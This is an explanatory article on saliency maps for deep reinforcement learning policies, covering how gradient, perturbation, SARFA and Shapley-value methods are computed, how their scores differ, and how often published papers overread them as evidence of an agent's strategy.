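# Saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning policies: how people misread them and whether they are faithful

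## What a saliency map of a trained policy is meant to show

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a neural network's input, showing how much each part of the input appears to matter to the network's output. Researchers first made these maps for networks that classify photographs, and later for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into an action. When the policy is a large neural network, inspecting its weights reveals almost nothing about why the agent chose a particular action, such as moving left. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) call saliency maps the most common approach to explaining agents that work from images.

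### The agent behind the map

Much of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven of these games from the picture and the score alone. In one of them, Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, draws each screen as 210 by 160 coloured pixels. Mnih and colleagues turned each screen grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They then stacked the last four screens, because a single still does not show which way the ball is travelling. The network therefore receives 28,224 brightness values and returns one number for each joystick action the game allows, which makes four in Breakout and eighteen in the submarine game Seaquest.

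The state is the situation the agent is in. Strictly, that means what the emulator holds in memory, such as where the ball is, how fast it is moving, and which bricks are left. The agent has no access to this memory and sees only pixels. Papers also use "state" for the stack of frames the agent receives. The difference matters little until someone tests a saliency map, when smudging the ball in the picture is a very different test from moving the ball in the game.

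The action is the joystick movement, and the reward is the change in the game's score. The return is the total of future rewards, discounted so that a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how *a* compares with what the policy would do on average.

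Mnih and colleagues' deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values and normally takes the action with the largest one. Other agents output logits, which are raw action scores that do not represent amounts of reward. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. Agents that output logits often have a separate output that estimates V(s). The part that chooses actions is then called the actor, and the part that estimates value is called the critic.

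### What people look for in the picture

A saliency map is usually shown as a coloured overlay on the game frame. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), blue marks the pixels that matter to the actor and red the pixels that matter to the critic. To make these maps, they blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed, so a bright patch means that the output is sensitive to blur there. Papers tend to describe this as the agent "attending to" the patch. This shorthand is convenient but probably causes much of the misreading, because it suggests that the agent has a reason for focusing on the patch, which a sensitivity score doesn't show.

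Debugging is the most modest use of a saliency map, because the map only has to suggest what to check by other means. Greydanus and colleagues studied partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that failed to avoid the ghosts. The maps highlighted the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts, so the researchers examined the reward scheme and found that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it.

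A harder task for a saliency map is to reveal that a policy scores well for the wrong reason. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained such policies. At the top of each frame they added a few "hint pixels" that encoded the move a strong expert agent would most probably make, and they trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks got random values in the same pixels. Both groups reached or passed human baseline scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. This is good evidence that a map can reveal a shortcut, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was.

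Greydanus and colleagues also made saliency maps of a Pong agent in which they had planted nothing. It beat the game's built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and hardly highlighted the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism and had overfitted to one particular opponent. They may be right, but the map measured only the saliency of the paddle and ball, and they ran no separate experiment to test their explanation.

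A saliency map most needs to be faithful when people use it to decide whether to trust a policy. An engineer misled by a map while debugging loses an afternoon, but someone who approves a policy because its map looks sensible may not learn that the map was wrong until the policy fails. Greydanus and colleagues describe convincing people to trust deep reinforcement learning agents as a notable hurdle, and Huber and colleagues, with health care and robotics in mind, insist that the highlighted pixels actually be relevant.

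### From photographs to games

The basic methods date from late 2013 and were developed for image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered portions of an image to find which ones mattered to a classifier's output. A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), instead took the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. This let them rank the pixels by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the score.

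Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to apply the derivative method to Atari. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used it on DQN agents and found that the maps highlighted the score pixels in several games. They took this as support for the claim that the network based its estimates on the score display, and they proposed training an agent without those pixels to investigate further. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) judged derivative maps generally poor in quality and hard to read, so they introduced the blurring method.

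Many more methods have appeared since then, but the way people use them has changed less. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) say that people typically map a few isolated frames from a trained agent and then interpret its strategy. They consider this prone to "post-hoc storytelling", so they instead total the saliency over whole objects, track the totals through training and compare them with measured behaviour.

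### What a game adds

If a photograph is correctly labelled "dog", a reader can check whether the saliency map highlights the dog. Simonyan and colleagues applied this idea by using their maps to locate objects in a public image-recognition contest. Checking a map this way is only a starting point, because a classifier may get the label right by relying on a caption printed at the bottom of the picture.

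A Breakout frame has no label marking the correct action. The only training signal is the score, which can come thousands of steps after the action that earned it. The frame also doesn't always make clear what is at stake. In Seaquest, the submarine can surface for air safely if it has picked up a diver but loses a life if it hasn't, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that only a few pixels distinguish the two situations. A saliency map that highlights those pixels could look like noise to someone who doesn't know the rule.

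A policy also makes many decisions in sequence, but a saliency map covers one input at one moment. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, observe that people use maps of reinforcement-learning agents to judge behaviour over many frames, while maps of classifiers mostly serve to explain one label. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single choice of action. "The agent aims at the gap in the wall" is a claim about the policy, so it requires an inference beyond what the map shows.

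The network's output also complicates interpretation because it can reflect both how good the situation is and which action is best. Wang and colleagues built a network with a separate stream for each and mapped both on Enduro, a driving game. The value stream's map highlighted the score and the road as far as the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream's map was nearly blank on an empty road but lit up when a car was directly ahead. Each map was reasonable for what its stream estimated, but a reader who mistook one for the other would have misunderstood what drove the steering.

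An ordinary DQN does not separate the value of the state from the preference among actions. Its Q-values combine the two, and the preference can be tiny by comparison. On Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 and an average gap between the best and second-best action of roughly 0.04. Suppose the Q-value for "left" is 15.04 and for "right" 15.00. Blurring one patch lowers both by 3, and the agent still goes left. Blurring another patch lowers only the value for "left", by 0.05, and the agent now goes right. A map of raw changes in Q-value would highlight the first patch and barely show the second, even though only the second blur changes the agent's action. Huber and colleagues complain that people who apply saliency maps to these agents often ignore this ambiguity.

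### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

All the maps described so far are post-hoc explanations, computed from a trained policy without changing it. The alternative is to build into the policy a component meant to make its decisions readable. For example, *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds an attention module to an Atari agent's network. The module weights different regions of the image, and these weights are displayed as a saliency map. The paper reports scores similar to those of the unmodified agent.

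Surveys usually call the alternative "intrinsic" explanation, but that word often has a narrower meaning. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, uses it for models simple enough for a person to follow, such as decision trees. A convolutional network with an attention module is not that simple. "Built-in" is a broader term that covers both kinds of model.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a built-in explanation isn't necessarily accurate just because the network uses the component it comes from. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified, and they want such explanations to pass the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their example is attention, which researchers had treated as self-explanatory until several studies cast doubt on it. This is an opinion paper about language models,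 but its distinctions carry over well to reinforcement learning policies.

### Faithful, plausible and misread

Jacovi and Goldberg focus on the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Some papers, including Huber and colleagues', call this fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

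Their illustration is an invented system that colours words in a text, supposedly to show which ones mattered to a model. It colours random nouns and other content words when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to rely on answers that come with sensible-looking maps, and they do better at their task, even though no map reflects how the model reached its answer. An improvement in people's performance with saliency maps therefore does not by itself establish that the maps are accurate.

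Researchers testing image classifiers found that certain saliency methods give much the same map after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In Breakout, such a map may neatly trace the ball, the paddle and the bricks because their edges are sharp, without showing anything about what the agent learned.

Breakout is the opposite case. Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it, and Atrey and colleagues show a frame in which the map highlights the tunnel. They made the map by perturbing pixels, and nothing in their account suggests that the highlighting was an error, because changing those pixels changed the network's output. Many readers would conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, the map did not highlight it with the same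 pattern and strength. The map could still be correct about the original frame, but it would be a mistake to infer a general skill from it.

Anyone using a saliency map needs to know whether it matches what determined the policy's output, and whether they have concluded only what it supports. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, sets a demanding standard for the first, in which a map picks out every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method meets such a standard for all models and inputs, and would rather know how faithful a method is for particular ones. They are firmer that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at a map. Someone who looks at a map and finds it right has measured its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the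 map.

Even a perfectly faithful map can be misread, so whether people read maps correctly has to be tested with different evidence. Zahavy and colleagues published a Seaquest saliency map that highlights a diver, whom the player is supposed to rescue. They wrote in the caption that the agent noticed the diver but "misunderstood" it "as an enemy" and shot at it. The shooting was visible in the game. The highlight, if the map is accurate, shows that the diver's pixels affected the network's estimate of value. But no saliency map, however faithful, could show that the network classified the diver as an enemy.

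## How the maps are computed and what their numbers mean

The colour of each pixel in a saliency map represents a number. Methods differ in what they change and which output they record, so the same region can be bright in one map and dark in another without either map being wrong. Below, x is the input the policy receives, x′ is the same input with part of it altered, and â is the action the policy chooses on x.

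### Working backwards through the network

Gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, are the derivative maps from the previous section. If f is the output under study, pixel i gets the score

S(i) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Each value in a gradient map is the absolute slope of the network's output as one pixel changes brightness and all the others stay the same. A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all 28,224 numbers in a DQN's input, so gradient maps take very little computation.

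A slope describes only the effect of very slight changes, and few people want to know about those. For example, a unit's output might rise with its input until the input reaches 1 and then stay flat at 1. At an input of 3 the slope is zero, so the gradient map is dark, even though removing the input would drop the output from 1 to 0. Greydanus and colleagues grant that gradients have a clear meaning, but object that changing an image along its gradient tends to make it unrealistic. A pixel can have a steep slope for a change that never occurs in the game.

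Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it divides up the size of the output instead of measuring slopes. It begins with the output for the chosen action and calls that number relevance. Each neuron then hands its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron i contributed zᵢⱼ (its activation times the connecting weight) to neuron j, the basic rule is

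Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a neuron has relevance 6 and three neurons in the previous layer contributed 3, 2 and 1 to it, those neurons receive relevance of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Repeating this layer by layer distributes the output over the pixels.

*Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) introduced an argmax variant, in which a neuron passes all its relevance back to its largest contributor. The neuron above would pass back 6, 0 and 0. The resulting maps are sparser and easier to read, but if two inputs contribute 3.0 and 2.9, the first can receive all the relevance and the second none. A dark pixel in an argmax map may therefore have mattered nearly as much as a bright one.

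Both versions trace how the network computed its output on this input, but they don't measure what the output would have been without the pixel. They also require access to the network's weights. Perturbation methods, which alter the picture, need only inputs and outputs, and Huber and colleagues give this as the main advantage of those methods.

### Blurring one patch at a time

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues starts with a blurred copy of the whole frame, A. A mask M is strongest at one location and fades with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. The altered frame mixes the original and the copy:

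x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the network receives the blurred copy near the chosen location and the original frame far from it. The location's score for the actor is half the squared change in the logits, summed over all actions:

S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(x) − zₐ(x′))²

Here zₐ is the logit of action *a*. The critic's score, ½ (V(x) − V(x′))², gives a second map of the same frame. Greydanus and colleagues computed scores only at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result to fit the game screen. Each map of their 80 by 80 frames therefore required 256 altered frames, and any detail finer than five pixels is interpolated.

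The score measures how much the logits change overall when one part of the image is blurred. Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding uncertainty about where things are. That suits a ball or a paddle, but it suits other information less well, because empty space and the inside of a large block of one colour look the same after blurring. If the agent moves down a corridor because there is no ghost in it, blurring the empty corridor will not reveal that.

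These agents received one frame at a time and kept a memory of earlier ones in a recurrent layer. The blur affected only the latest frame. In the Pong map where the agent's own paddle was bright and the ball was nearly dark, the dark ball therefore means only that blurring the ball in the latest frame made little difference to the logits. The agent could still have been following the ball through memory. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately by shrinking the memory values by 1 per cent and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball met the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

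The score is computed from logits instead of probabilities because the maps looked sharper. But adding the same amount to every logit raises the score, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and so cannot affect what the agent does.

### Masking whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, masked whole objects instead of patches. They located the objects in the frame, painted one over with the background colour and recorded how the Q-value of the chosen action changed. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, write the score as

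S = Q(x, â) − Q(x′, â)

A positive score means that the agent's value estimate for its chosen action is higher with the object there than without it, and a negative score means that it is lower. Squaring the scores would erase this distinction. The map scores objects that a person can name, such as "the diver", but only those the detector has been set up to find.

Occlusion, the older method from image classification, slides a blank square across the frame and computes the same kind of score at each position. Huber and colleagues write this score as 1 − Q(x′, â). For a given frame, it differs from the formula above only by a constant, so the two formulas give identical pictures when the scores are rescaled to fill the colour range.

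### A large change that leaves the decision alone

Suppose an agent's Q-values for three actions are (5, 4, 1), so it takes the first action. Masking object A changes them to (3, 2, −1). Masking object B changes them to (4.4, 4.6, 1).

Without A, every Q-value falls by 2, and half the sum of the squared changes is ½ (4 + 4 + 4) = 6. The first action still leads by the same margin, so the agent still takes it, and the softmax probabilities stay at about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. Without B, the first Q-value falls by 0.6, the second rises by 0.6 and the third does not change. Half the sum of the squared changes is 0.36, but the agent now takes the second action. A map of squared changes would make A almost seventeen times as bright as B, although only B affects the decision.

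The object-masking score doesn't fix this, because it measures only the change in the chosen action's value. That value falls by 2 when A is masked and by 0.6 when B is masked, so the score still ranks A above B.

It helps to split the squared score into two parts. One comes from the average change across the actions, and the other comes from how the individual changes differ from that average. With *n* actions, changes dₐ and average change *m*,

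½ Σₐ dₐ² = ½ n m² + ½ Σₐ (dₐ − m)²

For A the parts are 6 and 0, and for B they are 0 and 0.36. The meaning of the first part depends on the agent. In a DQN, it is a drop in expected reward, so A's high score correctly reflects that the agent expects to do worse without A. In an agent that outputs logits, a shift shared by all the actions does not change the action probabilities. Neither kind of shift is a reason to choose the first action over the second.

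### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to remove scores like A's. In their chess example, the strong program Stockfish plays White and moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of nearly every move, so both the blur-style scores and the object-masking score mark it as important.

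SARFA first turns the Q-values into softmax probabilities and measures how much probability the chosen action loses:

Δp = P(x, â) − P(x′, â)

Puri and colleagues call this part specificity, written Δp. It is 0 for A and 0.28 for B, where the probability of the first action falls from 0.72 to 0.44.

The other part, relevance, concerns the actions the agent did not choose. SARFA leaves out â, recomputes the softmax over the remaining actions, and compares the results before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. This standard measure is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The method then converts D into a number between 0 and 1 and combines it with Δp by a harmonic mean:

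K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. For B, the probabilities of the other two actions change only from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.97 and 0.03, so K is 0.99 and the final score is 0.43.

| Score | Masking A | Masking B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared change over all actions | 6 | 0.36 |
| Fall in the chosen action's Q-value | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fall in the chosen action's softmax probability | 0 | 0.28 |
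| SARFA | 0 | 0.43 |
| Does the chosen action change? | No | Yes |

SARFA is best implemented with the definition of K from Puri and colleagues. The appendix of Huber and colleagues' paper gives K as the divergence itself, which would reverse K's effect and cut B's score to about 0.01.

The relevance part is more debatable than the specificity part. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn makes another bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the move Stockfish played. Puri and colleagues conclude that the pawn is irrelevant to the move and should be dark on the map. But if the pawn makes the alternative worse, it is arguably part of why Stockfish preferred the move it played. Suppose the example above had a third object, C, and masking it raised the value of the third action from 1 to 5.5 and changed nothing else. The agent would switch to the third action, and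 the probability of the first action would fall by 0.39, more than it fell when B was masked. Yet SARFA would give C a score of only 0.36, below B's 0.43, because masking C reorders the other actions. SARFA therefore tends to score objects that support the chosen action higher than objects that make the alternatives worse.

SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward. In the Seaquest-sized example from the previous section, blurring a patch changed the Q-values for "left" and "right" from 15.04 and 15.00 to 14.99 and 15.00, which reversed the decision. SARFA gives that patch a score of about 0.02. If every reward were a hundred times larger, the agent would make the same choices, but the score would be about 0.83. This happens because SARFA converts the Q-values to softmax probabilities, which an ordinary DQN never uses; it simply takes the action with the largest Q-value. It is therefore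 reasonable to compare SARFA scores within one frame, but not between agents with different reward scales.

Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean over other ways of combining the two parts because its maps best matched the pieces that expert players had marked as important in chess puzzles. This agreement is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it does not show that Stockfish relied on those pieces.

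### Two cues that carry the same information

Every perturbation score so far comes from altering one thing at a time, which fails when the input contains the same information twice. If the output is max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two cues, and both cues equal 1, then setting either cue to zero leaves the output at 1. Both cues therefore score zero, even though setting them both to zero would reduce the output to zero. A gradient map does no better, because at a tie the slope is 1 for an increase in either cue and 0 for a decrease, and the result depends on which slope the software uses.

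Games often show the same information in two ways. A submarine's oxygen level, for example, might appear both as a bar and as a change of colour. A dark region in a one-at-a-time map can therefore mean either that the policy ignores the region or that it gets the same information from elsewhere.

Hiding several things at once brings the cues back. RISE, a method from image classification that Huber and colleagues tried on Atari agents, multiplies the frame by many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible:

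S(i) = (1 / pN) Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(i)

Here N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. If each cue is visible half the time, the output averages 1 whenever x₁ is visible. For a pixel that doesn't affect the output, the average is 0.75, because the output is zero only in the quarter of cases where both cues are hidden. The cues now stand out, but the irrelevant pixel still scores well above zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. LIME, another method from image classification, also hides random combinations of regions, then fits a weighted sum to the outputs and uses the weights as scores.

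Shapley values handle the two cues more exactly. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff fairly among players, which here are the features of the input. If the features are revealed to the policy one by one, each can be credited with the change in output when it appears. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ then adds nothing. In the other order x₂ gets the credit, so each cue's Shapley value is one half.

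In the general formula, v(C) is the output when the policy knows only the features in a set C, and *n* is the number of features:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly that set comes before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total change in output, features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the output must get none. If two outputs are added together, each feature's credit for the sum must also equal the sum of its credits for the two outputs.

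These guarantees cover how to divide credit, but Shapley values alone don't show whether a cue duplicates another or is needed for half of the output. If the output were the average of the two cues instead of the larger one, each cue would still get one half, but hiding either would now cut the output from 1 to 0.5. Hiding one cue at a time therefore distinguishes the two cases, and it makes sense to use both methods when cues may be duplicates.

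### What the policy does when a feature is missing

In the example, a hidden cue was set to zero. A real policy always receives a complete input, so v(C) needs a definition for when some features are hidden. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) provides one for reinforcement learning, in a framework called SVERL. It defines v(C) as the policy's average output over all the states the agent visits that match the current state on the known features, with more weight on states the agent visits more often.

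*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that turns right at a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and left at a sign with a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. With no information, the average probability of turning right is 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the first sign and raise the probability to 1, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

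This calculation uses the policy's output only at the two signs the car passes. The credits would therefore be the same for a policy that uses only the arrow and one that uses only the distance, as long as both made the same turns. The marginal approach instead fills in missing features with values from other states, whether or not the combination can occur. Here it would test the policy on a sign with a right arrow and a distance of 2 miles, which doesn't exist on this route. If the policy uses only the arrow, the arrow would then get a credit of 0.5 and the distance would get 0.

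Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning, and that neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree anyway. Both points are fair, but someone who wants to know whether a network uses the score display needs the marginal version or a direct test. The first approach can assign importance to a display that the network ignores, because the display's contents correlate with something the network does use.

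### Behaviour, performance and prediction

A Shapley value divides up whatever quantity v(C) represents, and the 2025 framework distinguishes three such quantities. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of taking a given action when the policy knows only the features in C. For performance, which the later paper calls "outcome", it is the return the agent would actually earn if it saw only those features in the current state but saw normally in every other state. For prediction, it is an estimate of the return, such as the critic's, averaged over the states that match the current one on the features in C.

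The road signs give three different answers. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the car can expect a return of 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Because the arrow and the distance are equally informative, each gets the credit shown here:

| What the credit explains | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
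| Performance: return earned | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign determines which way the car goes but doesn't affect its return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Guessing there would lower the average return from 9 to 4, and the two cues share the credit for that difference. The prediction credits only reflect that the first junction is farther from the destination than average and the second is closer.

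People easily confuse these quantities, and Beechey and colleagues wrote the 2023 paper partly to correct earlier work that had applied Shapley values to value functions. In one of their examples, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. It always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position, and the prediction credits for all nine squares are zero too. Yet in the position they show, the agent must block a line, and the two squares the opponent has marked in that line have the highest performance credits. The reverse happens in a small grid where the best move is always north. The vertical coordinate gets a prediction credit of −0.5 in the lower squares, although the agent would make the same moves and get the same return without that coordinate.

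Critic maps made by blurring measure what the value estimate responds to, so a caption such as "what the agent needs in order to play well" would claim too much. Testing that claim is harder, because it requires running the agent with the information missing and adding up the reward.

Performance credits can also be negative. In another grid, the best move is east in one square and north in all the others the agent visits. In a neighbouring square on the same row, knowing only the row makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake, so the row gets a negative credit there.

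Exact calculation is infeasible for images. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, and one 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so the number of sets has more than 2,000 digits. The largest game in the 2023 paper was Minesweeper on a four by four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, approximated the values by training one network to estimate v(C) and another to predict the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features, small enough to calculate exact values, the average squared error fell below 0.01. They went up to 36 features, where training still converged but they could not check the results against exact values.

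Atari frames are far larger than that. Beechey and colleagues mention grouping features as one way to reduce the computation, which in a game could mean treating each object as a single feature. Ten objects have only 1,024 possible subsets, but someone has to choose the objects, as with object masking.

Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour credit always averages to zero over all the states the policy visits, when each state is weighted by how often it occurs. The credits measure departures from the policy's average behaviour, and those departures cancel out. If a map averaged over an episode is blank for this reason, readers can't use it to tell which features mattered in particular states.

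People can also invent explanations for precise numbers. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's vertical position mattered more to its performance than its horizontal position. Two years later they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They say the original discussion was not entirely incorrect but considered only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value. In the same paper, they warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

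### Choices that change the picture

Two people can apply the same method to the same frame and get noticeably different maps, and the biggest factor is which output they explain. The state value or the largest Q-value is suitable for studying the agent's estimate of how good its situation is. An output that compares actions, such as the chosen action's probability or its lead over the runner-up, is better for studying why the agent chose that action. The squared change over all the logits registers any disturbance, which is useful for a first look, before there is a specific question. Huber and colleagues saw the difference between explaining value and explaining choice in their own maps. None of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the game's score display, while the other methods' maps regularly did. A high score indicates that the agent is doing well but doesn't favour any particular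 move.

Small patches separate neighbouring objects and can isolate a ball that is only a pixel or two wide, but they may leave most of a larger object in view, so the map understates that object's importance. Large patches hide whole objects and run faster, but they blend neighbouring objects together. When Huber and colleagues tuned occlusion, one-pixel patches did best on their measure of fidelity but took about 11 seconds per map, or about three hours for a thousand frames. Patches two pixels wide took under 3 seconds per map.

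The fill is what replaces the hidden pixels. Black is close to the background in most Atari games, so covering an object with a black patch nearly deletes it. In a game with a bright background, the patch would add a dark object. Grey has the same drawback almost everywhere, since a grey square adds edges and colour. Blur adds fewer new edges but leaves large flat areas unchanged. Huber and colleagues found that no fill was neutral, and that even maps made with blur reflected sensitivity to one type of change. A region that stays bright with two different fills is a more reliable finding than one that is bright with only one fill. In chess, a researcher can remove a piece, but some moves then become illegal, so Puri and colleagues compared only the moves that were legal both before and after the removal.

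Normalisation rescales the scores to fit the colour range. Scaling each frame to its own maximum makes faint patterns visible, which helps when studying one decision, but it also gives every frame the same peak brightness, however small its scores. B's squared change of 0.36 would appear at 6 per cent of full brightness in a frame with objects A and B, but at full brightness in a frame where only B mattered. Videos and comparisons between agents need one fixed scale, even if many frames then look nearly blank.

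The colour scale should match the kind of score. Squared changes are never negative, so shades of one colour are enough. Shapley values and object-masking scores can be positive or negative, so they need two colours that meet at a neutral zero. Otherwise, a feature that counts against an action will look like one that supports it. Greydanus and colleagues added their scores to one colour channel of the game frame. This keeps the game visible, but the highlight then depends on the colours already there. They switched the actor's map from blue to green for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro because blue was hard to see against those games' blue backgrounds.

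## Stating the claim that a map is taken to support

Researchers who publish a saliency map usually add a sentence about what the agent is doing, such as "the agent aims at the tunnel", and that sentence often goes well beyond what the map's scores show. Atrey and colleagues looked for such claims before running their own experiments. They examined 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four types of map, and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Six of the 11 had appeared at ICML, NeurIPS or AAAI, three of the field's main conferences.

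The 11 papers made 46 claims, and in every one they interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 of the claims (87 per cent), they also proposed what the policy had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the 46 (7 per cent) came with further experimental evidence.

| Type of map | Claims about focus | Also propose an explanation | Backed by further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
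| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 40 | 3 |

These figures rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to. A single paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), supplied 17 of the 46 claims and 17 of the 21 about gradient maps, so the zero in the first row mostly reflects one group's practice. Sorting the claims also took some judgement. Atrey and colleagues use Zahavy and colleagues' claim about the score display as an example of an explanation in their main text, but mark it as offering none in their appendix. The list also leaves out Greydanus and colleagues' hint-pixel study, in which the researchers planted the shortcut before making the maps. I would treat 7 per cent as a rough figure, though the share is still low when counted by paper, since only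 two of the 11 papers tested any of the listed claims.

Testing a claim can take little extra work. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added one pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on with its usual moves. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangular group of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

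Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) made the third tested claim, about Seaquest. They generated frames that maximised the Q-value of each action and found low oxygen in frames for every action, although going up is the only sensible response to low oxygen. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface for air. When they then ran the agent, it usually died of suffocation. This counts only loosely as a claim read off a saliency map, because the evidence came from synthetic game frames.

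### From bright pixels to a strategy

To conclude from a saliency map that "the agent aims at the tunnel," a reader must infer an object from pixels, a learned concept from the object, and a strategy over time from a single frame. Each inference needs evidence that the map does not contain.

A saliency score is assigned to a location in the image, so attributing it to the object there is an inference. Bogdanovic and colleagues (2015) studied Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. They wrote that the agent "correctly ignores" a distant line of cars in favour of more dangerous ones in the lower left. Their gradient map shows that small brightness changes in the lower left affect the output more, but the network might respond to that part of the screen regardless of what is in it. Testing whether the cars are responsible requires frames in which that area is empty and frames in which similar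 cars appear elsewhere. If they are, the bright area on the map should follow the cars.

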